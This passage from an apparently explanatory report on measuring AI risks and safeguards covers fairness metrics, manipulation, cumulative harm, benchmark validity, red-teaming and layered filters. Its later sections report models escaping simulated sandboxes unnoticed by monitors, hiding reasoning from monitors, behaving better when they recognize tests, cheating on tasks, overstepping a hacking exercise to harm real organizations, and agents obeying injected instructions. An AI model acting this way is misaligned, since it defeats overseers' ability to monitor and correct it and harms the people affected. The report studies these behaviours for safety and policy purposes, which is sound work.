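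Smuha (2025) similarly argues in *The European Union's AI Act* that inspectors can observe and measure the danger from a chemical or a machine, but rights are "political constructs". Whether an interference breaches a right depends on the right, the local context, and whether the interference is necessary in a democratic society. For example, a facial recognition camera might be justified in a search for a kidnapped child but not at a political protest, even if its error rate is the same in both places. Smuha therefore doubts that a technical standard could specify how to measure risks to rights and how much remaining risk is acceptable. The people who write such standards are mostly engineers and computer scientists, who rarely know the case law.

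Gasiola and colleagues think rights and measurement are compatible. Courts already judge how serious an interference is when they decide whether it is proportionate. *Click, Branch, Audit* (2026), a toolkit for assessing how large online platforms affect rights, similarly distinguishes violations, which people usually treat as a yes-or-no matter, from interferences, which vary in degree. An assessor can therefore rank interferences without a unit of measurement.

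If a ranking shows only that a "serious" interference is worse than a "moderate" one, and not by how much, nobody can calculate whether a 10% chance of the first is worse than a 50% chance of the second. Gasiola and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assess severity first and estimate probabilities only for systems above a certain severity. That would save effort, but the regulator would still have to weigh severity against probability for the remaining systems. A ranking can show that one design interferes less with people's rights than another, but not that the better design is acceptable, which is the judgement Article 9(5) requires.

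### Two fairness metrics with opposite verdicts

Discrimination also lacks a standard measure, because researchers have developed many numerical measures of fairness and these can conflict. Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide on loan applications from two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, the system approves 90% of the people who would repay and 10% of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
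| --- | --- | --- |
| Would repay | 600 | 300 |
| Approved, among those who would repay | 540 (90%) | 270 (90%) |
| Would not repay | 400 | 700 |
| Approved, among those who would not repay | 40 (10%) | 70 (10%) |
| Approved, among all applicants | 580 (58%) | 340 (34%) |

A bank has decided in advance to allow a gap of no more than five percentage points in loan approval rates between groups. Its system passes under one common metric, equal opportunity, because the gap is zero among the people who would repay. It fails under another, demographic parity, because the gap is 24 points among all applicants.

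A more accurate system would not resolve the conflict. In each group:

approval rate = p × t + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the share of applicants who would repay, t is the approval rate among them, and f is the approval rate among the rest. When t and f are the same in both groups but p differs, the overall approval rates match only if t equals f. The system would then approve applicants equally often whether or not they would repay, which would make it useless to the bank. A perfect system would approve 60% of group A and 30% of group B, so the gap would grow to 30 points.

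The choice of metric depends partly on why the groups differ. If people in group B have less money because employers discriminated against them, equal opportunity lets the effects of that discrimination carry over into lending. But if the bank approved 580 people in group B, as it does in group A, at least 280 of them would be unable to repay, and many of those would end up worse off. Testing the software cannot settle which of these injustices is greater.

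Equal opportunity is also hard to check, because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. The bank has to choose its metric beforehand, like any other criterion, and defend that choice to the people it turns down.

### Manipulation

Researchers can measure fairly well how much a chatbot changes people's minds. Suppose 1,000 people discuss a political question with a chatbot and another 1,000 read a neutral text. If 200 people in the first group change their opinion and 50 in the second do, the chatbot changed about 150 minds. Another team could repeat the experiment and compare its result with the first.

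But the experiment does not measure how many of the 150 people the chatbot manipulated and how many it persuaded with good arguments. Measuring that would require an agreed definition of manipulation, which is missing. Smuha describes the AI Act as prohibiting the use of AI to manipulate behaviour in a way that circumvents a person's free will, but no test detects that directly. Counting false statements would catch some manipulation, but a chatbot can also manipulate someone with true statements, for instance by choosing those that play on a particular fear. Asking people afterwards whether they felt manipulated would miss cases where the manipulation worked so well that they didn't notice it.

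The link between manipulation and damage is also weak. Ziosi and colleagues class manipulation as a diffuse harm to society, along with the erosion of trust. Even if researchers agreed that a chatbot had manipulated 150 people, they would still have to decide how much harm a changed opinion does, and whether it does more in the week before an election.

### Psychological harm that builds up

The formula for the assistant in the worked example counts harmful answers. Someone who talks to a chatbot every night for a year might become steadily more isolated without receiving an answer that a reviewer would mark as harmful. The measured harm rate and the estimated risk would both be zero.

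Gasiola and colleagues attribute this kind of error to the choice of event. A single social media post may affect a user's mental health only slightly, so the risk per post looks low, but the effects accumulate over many posts and many users. Suppose each conversation with a chatbot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering a crisis. A person who has 1,000 conversations a year has about a 9.5% chance of at least one crisis. This calculation assumes that the conversations are independent. If the harm builds up, the thousandth conversation may be far more dangerous than the first, and a test of single conversations would miss the increase.

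A company would have to measure harm per person over months. Psychologists have questionnaires for depression and loneliness, so definitions and units are less of a problem here than with manipulation. Designing the study is harder. Lonely people may be more likely to use a chatbot in the first place, so simply comparing users with non-users could make loneliness look like an effect of chatbot use when it was a cause. A randomized trial would avoid this, but the company might replace the model before the results arrived, as happened with Anthropic's laboratory trial.

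Individual cases come to light sooner. Ziosi and colleagues cite a 2025 news report about a lawsuit against OpenAI by the parents of a teenager who died by suicide. Such cases can show how severe the harm might be, but not how often it happens. Expert review does not provide a standard measure either, since the three psychiatrists who rated chatbot answers disagreed most about suicide and self-harm.

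### Loss of control

The risk of permanently losing control of a powerful AI system is hard to measure mainly because, as Ziosi and colleagues point out, there is no relevant historical data. The damage itself could be counted in deaths or money. Developers can test for behaviour that might lead to a loss of control, such as a model switching off its monitoring in a simulated office. But nobody has observed how often such behaviour leads to disaster, so the link between test results and damage is unknown. Ziosi and colleagues add that tests might become less accurate as models become more capable. For example, a model might recognize a test and behave better than it would in real use.

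Suppose a developer runs 1,000 simulations and the model never tries to escape its controls. Gasiola and colleagues note that a frequentist, who bases probabilities on observed frequencies, may put the probability of an attempt at zero, while a Bayesian, who updates a prior estimate, will put it above zero. A Bayesian who starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely gets about 0.1%. A cautious assessor could use the highest rate that is reasonably consistent with the results. A model that tries to escape at rate r has a probability of (1 − r)^n of making no attempt in n independent simulations. For 1,000 simulations, this probability stays above 5% until r reaches about 0.3%.

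A company that treats "never observed" as "zero" has a reason to collect little data. After only ten simulations with no observed harm, its estimate would be zero, although the true rate could be as high as 26% by the cautious method. Gasiola and colleagues call such strategic choices "risk hacking" and recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability. That would prevent the worst abuses, but all the estimates would still describe only the simulation.

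### How a benchmark score comes to stand for a harm

When a company cannot measure a harm, it often measures a substitute, such as the score on a benchmark, which is a set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. To make a benchmark for bias, researchers define bias, write questions that should reveal it, and average the scores. A developer then publishes the average under the heading "bias", and readers may take a better score to mean less discrimination.

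Each step could break the connection between the test and the harm. That would reduce the test's construct validity, the extent to which it measures the concept it is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the same as a model's abilities. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles from leading conferences, warns that weak links between test tasks and what they are meant to measure can misdirect research and policy.

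Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested these links by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They grouped the benchmarks by concept, such as bias or refusal, and compared how the models ranked on each one. If two benchmarks both measure bias, their rankings should be similar to each other and less similar to the ranking from a benchmark for something else, such as reasoning.

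Safety benchmarks meant to measure the same concept often agreed only weakly. A company looking for the least biased model could therefore choose a different one depending on which bias benchmark it used. In some cases, benchmarks with a similar format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept.

BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, asks questions about short scenarios involving people from different social groups. BBQ-accuracy is the share of questions a model answers correctly. Desai and colleagues found that its rankings of models matched those of reasoning benchmarks more closely than those of other bias benchmarks. Yet companies often report no other bias benchmark when they release a commercial model. A company could switch to a model that reasons better, see its score rise, and wrongly conclude that the risk of discrimination had fallen.

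Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between two benchmarks may mean that one is poor, or that they measure different but legitimate aspects of a broad concept. In either case, a single score cannot represent the whole harm. The study also left out tests that involve more than one exchange with the model, to save computation, so it did not examine benchmarks for harms that build up over a conversation.

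Even a valid benchmark can lose its value once people rely on it. NIST warns that organizations can game or oversimplify measurements, come to rely on them in unexpected ways, and overlook differences between the groups affected. It adds that the people harmed may not be users of the system. For example, someone whose loan application a bank rejects may never have seen the software that assessed it.

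### Comparison with human performance

A company might try to avoid these problems by asking whether its system does less harm than the people it replaces. NIST agrees that a system meant to augment or replace human work needs some baseline for comparison, but says the baseline is hard to standardize because AI systems do different tasks from people and do tasks differently.

Comparing an assistant's overall error rate with that of trained advisers can be misleading, because people may bring only hard questions to an adviser but ask the assistant everything. Suppose advisers make mistakes in 3% of their cases. If 90% of the assistant's questions are easy, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 10% are hard, with an error rate of 5%, its overall rate is 0.95%. That is about a third of the advisers' rate, even though the assistant does worse than they do on hard questions.

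Giving both the same hard questions would correct for this, but it might create another distortion, because a written test may not let an adviser ask follow-up questions, notice that a client is distressed, or arrange another appointment. The company also has to choose which people to compare the system with, since an average adviser and an excellent one set different standards. Ziosi and colleagues find that evaluations with representative numbers of human participants are uncommon, apart from basic exercises in which people try to make a model misbehave.

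### What organizations do instead

The easiest substitute for a measurement is a scale of words such as "low", "moderate" and "high", which lets an organization record a harm it cannot count. Several proposals for rating severity split the judgement into parts, such as how serious an interference is and how long it lasts, so assessors at least have to consider the same things. But the scale does not show how far a "moderate" risk is from an unacceptable one, and it has the same problems as risk matrices.

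Some organizations create their own scores. Ziosi and colleagues find that several works on frontier AI mention measures for evaluation results with little or no explanation of how they were derived. Suppose a company's staff rate conversations for manipulation from 0 to 10, and the average falls from 6 to 4 after an update. If the raters and instructions have stayed the same, the company has some evidence of improvement. But it cannot conclude that manipulation has fallen by a third, and outsiders cannot compare its 4 with another company's 4.

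Human rights impact assessments examine a system in its setting instead of reducing it to a score. In the Council of Europe's HUDERIA method, assessors start with the system's context, involve the people it may affect, rate the possible effects on their rights, and end with a plan to reduce those effects. Such an assessment can reveal harms that a benchmark designer never thought of. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024) also stresses that developers can use the assessment during design to compare options and discard those that protect rights less well.

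*The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* says that fundamental rights impact assessments depend on experts and that organizations cannot fully automate them. Two competent teams could therefore reach different conclusions about the same system. Ziosi and colleagues add that the aspects to assess, such as well-being or fairness, remain underspecified, and that methods for involving affected people are limited or little used.

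Many people working with high-risk AI also do not know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically, according to a 2025 report by FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, which drew on interviews with providers, deployers and experts. The AI Act will require some deployers, including public bodies, to carry out rights assessments, and provides for an automated tool to simplify the work. Smuha expects the result to be box-ticking. That seems likely unless someone with the power to block the system reads the completed assessment.

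Ziosi and colleagues report that other researchers propose consulting the public, for example through panels drawn from different interested groups. A panel could help the bank choose between equal opportunity and demographic parity, since that is a question of values, but it could not find out how many people a chatbot had made lonelier. Its verdict would also depend on its members, and a panel of typical customers might include nobody from the group most at risk.

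The last option is to leave the harm out. Ziosi and colleagues find that frontier developers tend to analyse similar dangers, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They rely on capability thresholds, which work poorly for rights because a model's abilities do not show whether it will discriminate. A developer can reasonably keep its policy on catastrophes short and cover discrimination elsewhere. But if no other policy sets an acceptance criterion for discrimination, a system cannot fail approval for it. Leaving the harm out treats the risk as zero, though NIST points out that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that it is either high or low.

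A provider of a high-risk system has less freedom to do this, because Article 9 names fundamental rights. But Smuha notes that a provider might read Article 9(3), which covers only the risks that providers can reasonably reduce, as permission to ignore the rest. On another reading, which fits the Act's stated aims better, a system may not go on the market if it has an unacceptable risk that the provider cannot reduce.

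### The case for prohibitions

Some people conclude that regulators should not use measured limits for rights at all. The digital rights group Access Now argued for a rights-based approach instead of a risk-based one when the European Commission consulted on AI regulation. A limit on risk implies that some harm is acceptable if the benefits are large enough. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* rejects this for high risks to fundamental rights, which it argues cannot count as acceptable under Article 9(5) unless the Act makes a specific exception.

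The AI Act prohibits several practices outright, including inferring emotions at work or in schools and collecting facial images indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases. An inspector therefore only has to establish whether an employer's software infers emotions, not how many employees it has distressed, and the employer cannot escape the ban by choosing a favourable metric.

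Prohibitions still require some judgement. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the Act allows emotion recognition at work for medical purposes, because legislators weighed the harm against the benefit. The ban on exploiting vulnerable people applies only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, so the authorities still have to assess how severe and how probable the harm is, both of which are hard to measure.

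A ban works best when inspectors can recognize the practice from a system's purpose or design and society can do without it. A ban would work badly in lending, because almost any useful system would fail some measure of fairness, as would most human loan officers. A rule against losing control of an AI system would be useless, because a breach would be discovered too late. A rule that no model may alter its own monitoring would be easier to enforce. The FAA's design requirements for some cabin safety equipment work in a similar way.

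The same approach could help with psychological harm. A company could forbid its designers to build an assistant that discourages people from ending a conversation or seeking help elsewhere, and reviewers could test whether the assistant does this. The company would still not know how much harm the assistant causes over a year of use, so it would also have to follow some users over time.

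## Measuring how far safeguards have reduced the risk

The worked example assumed that the company's filter catches 80% of harmful answers. To check this, the company would run the filter on answers that reviewers have already judged harmful. If the filter stops 80 out of 100, its true catch rate probably lies between about 71% and 87%. This result is good enough for the €1 million limit, which requires a catch rate of only 50%, but not for the roughly 82% the company needs once it applies its safety margin.

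Measuring the rate to within one percentage point would take about 6,000 harmful answers. The assistant produces one in every 10,000 answers, so reviewers would have to search 60 million, which is 30 years of use. The company will therefore write most of its test cases itself, and these may be easier for the filter to catch than real ones.

These are mistakes that nobody intends. Testing gets harder when people are trying to defeat the safeguard.

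### Attacking a safeguard to test it

The cheapest test is an automated attack. Software sends thousands of harmful requests, often reworded by another language model, and counts the useful answers to calculate a failure rate for that set of requests. Developers can rerun the test after every change, so it is good for comparing two versions of a filter, but it covers only the kinds of attack that someone thought to include.

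Expert red teams, groups of specialists who play the attacker, change their approach as they learn how the safeguard responds. They may make thousands of attempts to get one success, so the percentage of attempts that fail means little. The time they took to get through is more useful, because it measures how much effort an attack would take people of similar skill.

A bug bounty pays outsiders for each weakness they report. It can attract people the developer would not have thought to hire. But the developer rarely knows how hard participants tried. If nobody claims the reward, the safeguard may be strong or the reward may be too small. Someone who finds a weakness also has little reason to report it if they could gain more by using it.

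Someone also has to decide which attacks succeeded, and any successes they miss make the safeguard look stronger than it is. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) faced a similar problem when it used an automated monitor to count how often models cheated in its tests. It refined the monitor several times and checked it against cases people had identified by hand, but it still treats its counts as lower bounds.

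A test may also cover less than readers assume. Anthropic published its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos Preview in April and corrected it three days later to clarify that its red team had attacked one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system. The difference matters because an attacker might be able to bypass a component without defeating it.

Counts from everyday use cannot replace such tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in early testing Anthropic's filters blocked about 55% fewer requests on Claude Fable 5.2 than on the previous version. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Suppose the old filter blocked 1,000 requests, of which 100 were harmful, and the new one blocks 450. If those 450 include all 100 harmful requests, the new filter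 lets through 550 more harmless requests and no more harmful ones. If they include only 45 of the harmful requests, the other 55 now get through. The drop in blocks is the same in both cases, so to check Anthropic's statement, outsiders would need to know what share of harmful requests the filters catch.

### What recent tests found

A universal jailbreak is a general way around a model's safety rules. In December 2025 the British government announced, in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that the time AISI's red team needed to find one had risen from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. But every system AISI tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass, so a developer whose acceptance criterion was "no known bypass" would have had to reject all of them.

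AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) examines monitoring, a different safeguard. A monitor is typically a second AI system that reviews an AI agent's actions, and often its written reasoning, to stop the agent before it does harm. AISI had models try to break out of simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions.

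According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

The 45% excludes the runs in which the model refused to try, 64% of the total. If the model refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs there. A developer judging the monitor alone needs the 45%, because the monitor had nothing to catch when the model refused. The 16% measures the monitor and the model's refusals together, but it is useful only if the model would refuse as often in real use. Neither number is the residual risk of the finished product, because AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

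### No failures in 3,000 attempts

The cautious method applied to the simulated escapes in the previous section also works when a safeguard withstands every attempt in a test. If the failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in 3,000 independent attempts is (1 − p)^3000, which drops to 5% when p reaches about 0.1%. So even after a test with no failures, the failure rate could be as high as about 0.1% at 95% confidence, or about 1,000 failures in a million real attempts. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same limit.

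| Attempts without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures in a million real attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't show that. One failure in 3,000 attempts raises the highest plausible rate to about 0.16%. If the scorer notices only half of the successful attacks, a clean result on 3,000 attempts is no stronger evidence than one on 1,500, and the highest plausible rate is 0.2%.

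A developer that can accept 100 failures in a million attempts therefore needs 30,000 attempts without a failure. Software can make that many quickly, but a human tester who made 50 careful attempts a day would need 600 working days.

### Attackers who adapt

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and that the test contains the same mix of attacks as real use. Attackers break both assumptions because they learn from each refusal, abandon attacks that fail and repeat the ones that work.

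Many automated tests are also less varied than their size suggests. Suppose the 3,000 requests consist of 30 methods with 100 versions each, and all the versions of a method tend to succeed or fail together. The test resembles 30 trials more than 3,000. Even if none of the requests succeed, the safeguard could be vulnerable to nearly 10% of methods of this kind. The test also provides almost no information about other kinds of methods, which attackers will look for once the familiar ones stop working.

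One discovery can also change the failure rate for everyone. Suppose 10,000 people make 100 attempts each over a year, and the safeguard fails 0.1% of the time. That gives 1,000 failures in a million attempts. If someone posts a universal jailbreak online halfway through the year and everybody uses it from then on, there are about 500,000 failures. The original measurement could still have been accurate for the attacks known at the time.

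A safeguard's failure rate per attempt understates the risk from someone who keeps trying, even if they learn nothing from failed attempts. If the rate is 0.1%, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the developer closes the account after 20 suspicious requests, the chance falls to 2%, unless the person can easily open another account. Limiting the number of attempts can therefore reduce the risk more than improving the filter.

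This is a good reason to report the time and skill a bypass took, as AISI does, alongside any failure rate. Seven hours of expert work would probably deter a curious amateur but would hardly deter a criminal group with a month to spare.

### Layers that fail together

Developers often combine several safeguards in the hope that one will catch what another misses. How much this helps depends on whether they miss the same things:

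share that gets through = share the first layer misses × share of those that the second layer also misses

If two filters each miss 1% of harmful requests, the first lets through 10,000 out of a million. If the filters' errors are independent, the second misses 1% of those 10,000, so 100 requests (0.01%) get past both. But if the second filter misses a fifth of what gets past the first, 2,000 requests (0.2%) get past both, which is 20 times as many.

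Testing each filter separately would not reveal the difference, because each misses 1% of harmful requests in both cases. There are good reasons to expect the worse case. Developers may train both filters on similar examples or build them from the same language model, and a request disguised well enough to mislead one filter will often mislead the other.

The developer should instead test the second filter on requests that got past the first. Collecting 300 of these takes about 30,000 harmful requests, and if the second filter stops all 300, the developer can conclude only that it misses no more than about 1% of such requests. Choosing layers that work in different ways may be easier. For example, a filter that reads requests and an identity check on new customers are unlikely to have the same weakness.

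Monitoring an AI agent's actions and monitoring its written reasoning may not provide two such layers, because an agent that is hiding its actions might also leave fewer traces in its reasoning, which would weaken both layers together. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing down any working, which leaves a monitor less to read. Some of these problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models AISI had tested managed at most six-minute problems. 凤凰网科技 reports that in OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after the company told them that a monitor was watching.

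*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from AISI (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

### Models that recognize tests

Some safeguards are trained into the model, such as refusing harmful requests or respecting the limits of a task. Developers test these by staging situations in which the model could misbehave and watching what it does. The results are only informative if the model would behave the same way in real use, and models increasingly detect when a situation is staged.

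In Anthropic's automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2's behaviour, an investigator used tools for reading the model's internal states, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of being in a test had shaped a concrete choice. The judge gave such a score to 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on LessWrong, quotes these results from the model's system card, the document in which a developer reports its tests.

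AISI's figure is higher. In 96% of runs in one test before the model's release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider this without concluding that it is being tested or acting differently, so the two percentages measure different things and the gap between them is not a disagreement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites 29% for an earlier model, which is the share of transcripts where the model privately considered that it might be in a test. Neither percentage can be combined with that figure to show a trend, for the same reason.

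Anthropic's figure implies that the model's choices in a large share of the audit may differ from its choices elsewhere. But, as cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in behaviour.

As a rough bound, suppose the model never misbehaves when it treats a situation as a test, and never mistakes real use for a test. If it treated 43% of audit runs as tests, the audit would detect 57% of the real rate of misbehaviour, so the real rate would be about 1.8 times the measured one. At 96%, it would be 25 times. AISI's figure does not count changes in behaviour, so it gives no reason to believe the multiple is that high. A multiple of 1.8 could be too low, though, since the scenarios most likely to elicit misbehaviour are probably also the easiest to recognize as staged.

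Experiments on how much models change their behaviour when told they are being tested have had mixed results. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that models tend to cheat on, saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The share of runs in which the model cheated fell from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. peralice describes the work as very tentative, and it tested only this one change, chosen because it had been the most revealing in earlier experiments.

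*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured shifted its success rate substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. This may explain the result for Fable 5.2, because the added line hinted at what the benchmark was about.

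All six OpenAI models did worse in the tests than in real use, so a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research found Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when they are being tested for safety.

A model can also be wrong about whether it is in a test. In July, AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organizations.

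AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad conduct in a test as important evidence even if the model appears to believe that nothing is real.

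That advice seems right, and it means that good conduct in a test counts for less than it used to, though bad conduct still counts heavily against a model. Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. A company with a numerical limit on risk could have stated how much of its margin that uncertainty used up.

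### From a lower failure rate to less harm

Even an accurate failure rate doesn't measure harm by itself, because the harm that remains from deliberate misuse also depends, as in the models of cyberattacks, on how many people try, how often each of them tries, and how much extra harm each can do after getting through. Suppose a developer halves its safeguard's failure rate from 0.2% to 0.1% per attempt. A thousand casual users try to misuse the model 10 times each, and 20 determined attackers try 5,000 times each.

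| | Get through at 0.2% | Get through at 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 casual users | About 20 | About 10 |
| 20 determined attackers | 20 | 20 |

The improvement halves the number of casual users who succeed but stops almost none of the determined attackers. If those 20 attackers would do most of the damage, total harm barely falls.

The developer also rarely knows how many people are trying to get past its safeguards. It can count the requests it blocks and the accounts it closes, but not the people who get through unnoticed.

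The last factor, extra harm, depends on what people could do without the model. If half of the attackers whom a safeguard stops get equivalent help from another company's model, the safeguard prevents only half as much harm as its failure rate suggests. The alternative may also come from the same company. When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, Anthropic answers with a different model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. An attacker then loses the difference between Fable's help and the help the other model provides.

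Each failure also does more damage as models become more capable. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from Anthropic's system card for trials in which people used Mythos 5.2 on two research tasks. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with Opus 5.5.

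If harm rose in proportion to the time saved, a safeguard on Mythos 5.2 would have to fail 44% less often than one on Opus 5.5 to leave the same risk. Time saved is a crude proxy for harm, because a plan that a model produces quickly may not work, and no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Still, if a developer's safeguards keep failing at the same rate while its models improve, the residual risk rises.

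### Standards, outside testers and precaution

Published testing standards would make results easier to compare. A useful standard would require developers to report how many attempts and distinct methods they tried, how long the testers worked and how skilled they were, which safeguards were on, and how often the scorer missed a success. It would also specify the denominator, since the result of AISI's sandbox test is 45% or about 16% depending on whether refusals are included. For tests of a model's conduct, it could require developers to run each scenario with and without clues that the model is being tested, and to publish the difference. The EU's unfinished harmonised standards could eventually cover some of this.

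Standardizing the attacks would be a mistake, because developers could train their safeguards to block that fixed set, and attackers could read it to see what it left out. It would be better to publish the procedure but keep the attacks secret and replace them regularly.

Outside testers have less reason than the developer to want a particular result, and they can contribute methods that the company lacks. For instance, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) simulated the work that models do inside AI companies to test whether pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 would sabotage safety research. But the developer controls access to its models. In *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Jones (2026) reports that Anthropic released that model in September without AISI's tests, the first time it had done so. A company may have innocent reasons for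 skipping a test, but outsiders cannot tell whether it had such a reason or feared failing. A model can also recognize an outsider's test as easily as the developer's own.

A developer can also apply strong safeguards before it has proof that a model is dangerous, as Anthropic did in May 2025. Anthropic now offers its most capable model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for access to Mythos.

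A developer that applies safeguards as a precaution doesn't have to establish exactly how dangerous the model is, but it still has to know how well the safeguards work. Vetting customers reduces the number of people who can try to misuse the less restricted version. That may do more against determined attackers than further improving a filter they will eventually beat, although they can still steal a vetted customer's account.

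The Institute for Security and Technology argues that testing before release is still necessary but can no longer be the main means of control, and that more of the work should shift to staged release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorization. Staged release provides evidence of how the model behaves with its first users in real use, rather than in a test. Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI is starting to directly track the difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in real use. Staged release suits harms that are frequent, visible and small enough to tolerate while the developer learns from them. It offers little protection against an attacker who waits for the full release, or against a harm that must not happen even once.

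## Changes in use and threats after approval

The company in the worked example approved its assistant because the expected harm, €0.4 million a year, was below its limit of €1 million. Suppose people then start asking about medicines, and these questions come to make up 5% of the 2 million the assistant answers each year. One in 500 of the answers about medicines is harmful, and the filter, which the company tested on other topics, catches only half of these. The other questions still produce 190 harmful answers, of which 38 get past the filter. The medicine questions produce another 200, of which 100 get through. The residual risk is now €1.38 million a year, which is over the limit, although nobody has changed the model or the filter.

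A company may correctly judge that the remaining risk is acceptable for the system and users it has at the time. That judgment can become wrong when users and their inputs change, when someone connects the model to new tools, when people learn to get more out of the model, when attackers improve, or when the supplier updates the model.

### Users and inputs

A model's performance can change from month to month even if nobody alters the model. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of AI in US hospitals, describes how a model for diagnosing COVID-19 performed over its first 19 weeks in use. Overall, it gave a patient with the disease a higher score than a patient without it about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but this rate varied between 66% and 74% in different parts of the period. A hospital that required at least 70% would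 have passed the model at some times and failed it at others.

A system may perform differently when it is used on a different population from the one its developer studied. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, hundreds of US hospitals used the model before anyone evaluated it independently. An evaluation of 38,455 hospitalizations then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had not noticed because they see alerts one patient at a time. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* attributes most failures of predictive AI in healthcare to such differences between populations.

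The Epic model may have performed this badly in those hospitals from the start. But a change in patients alone can make a model's alerts less reliable. In the check, the model flagged 33% of patients with sepsis and 17% of those without. At those rates, about 12% of alerts are correct when 6.6% of patients have sepsis, but only about 6% are correct if a hospital extends the model to healthier wards where 3% have it.

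### Tools and permissions

In *The model may not be your biggest risk*, Lorica (2026) argues that a mediocre model with permission to change many records can be more dangerous than a stronger one with little access. Lorica cites news reports of an AI agent that deleted users' files without being asked and a coding tool that uploaded entire codebases without clear consent. An agent can also follow hostile instructions hidden in an email or a web page, and if it has tools, the result can be an unauthorized payment rather than just a bad answer.

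Suppose the company lets its assistant cancel subscriptions and change customers' addresses. The filter checks only answers, not actions, so its 80% catch rate does not apply to the new risk. The original formula has no term for actions either. The company therefore needs a new risk assessment, even if the model is the same.

### Improvements after training

People can also get a model to do more than its developer did in testing. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in the second *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training, such as refining it for particular tasks and letting it use more computing power when it answers. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* notes that the company can improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

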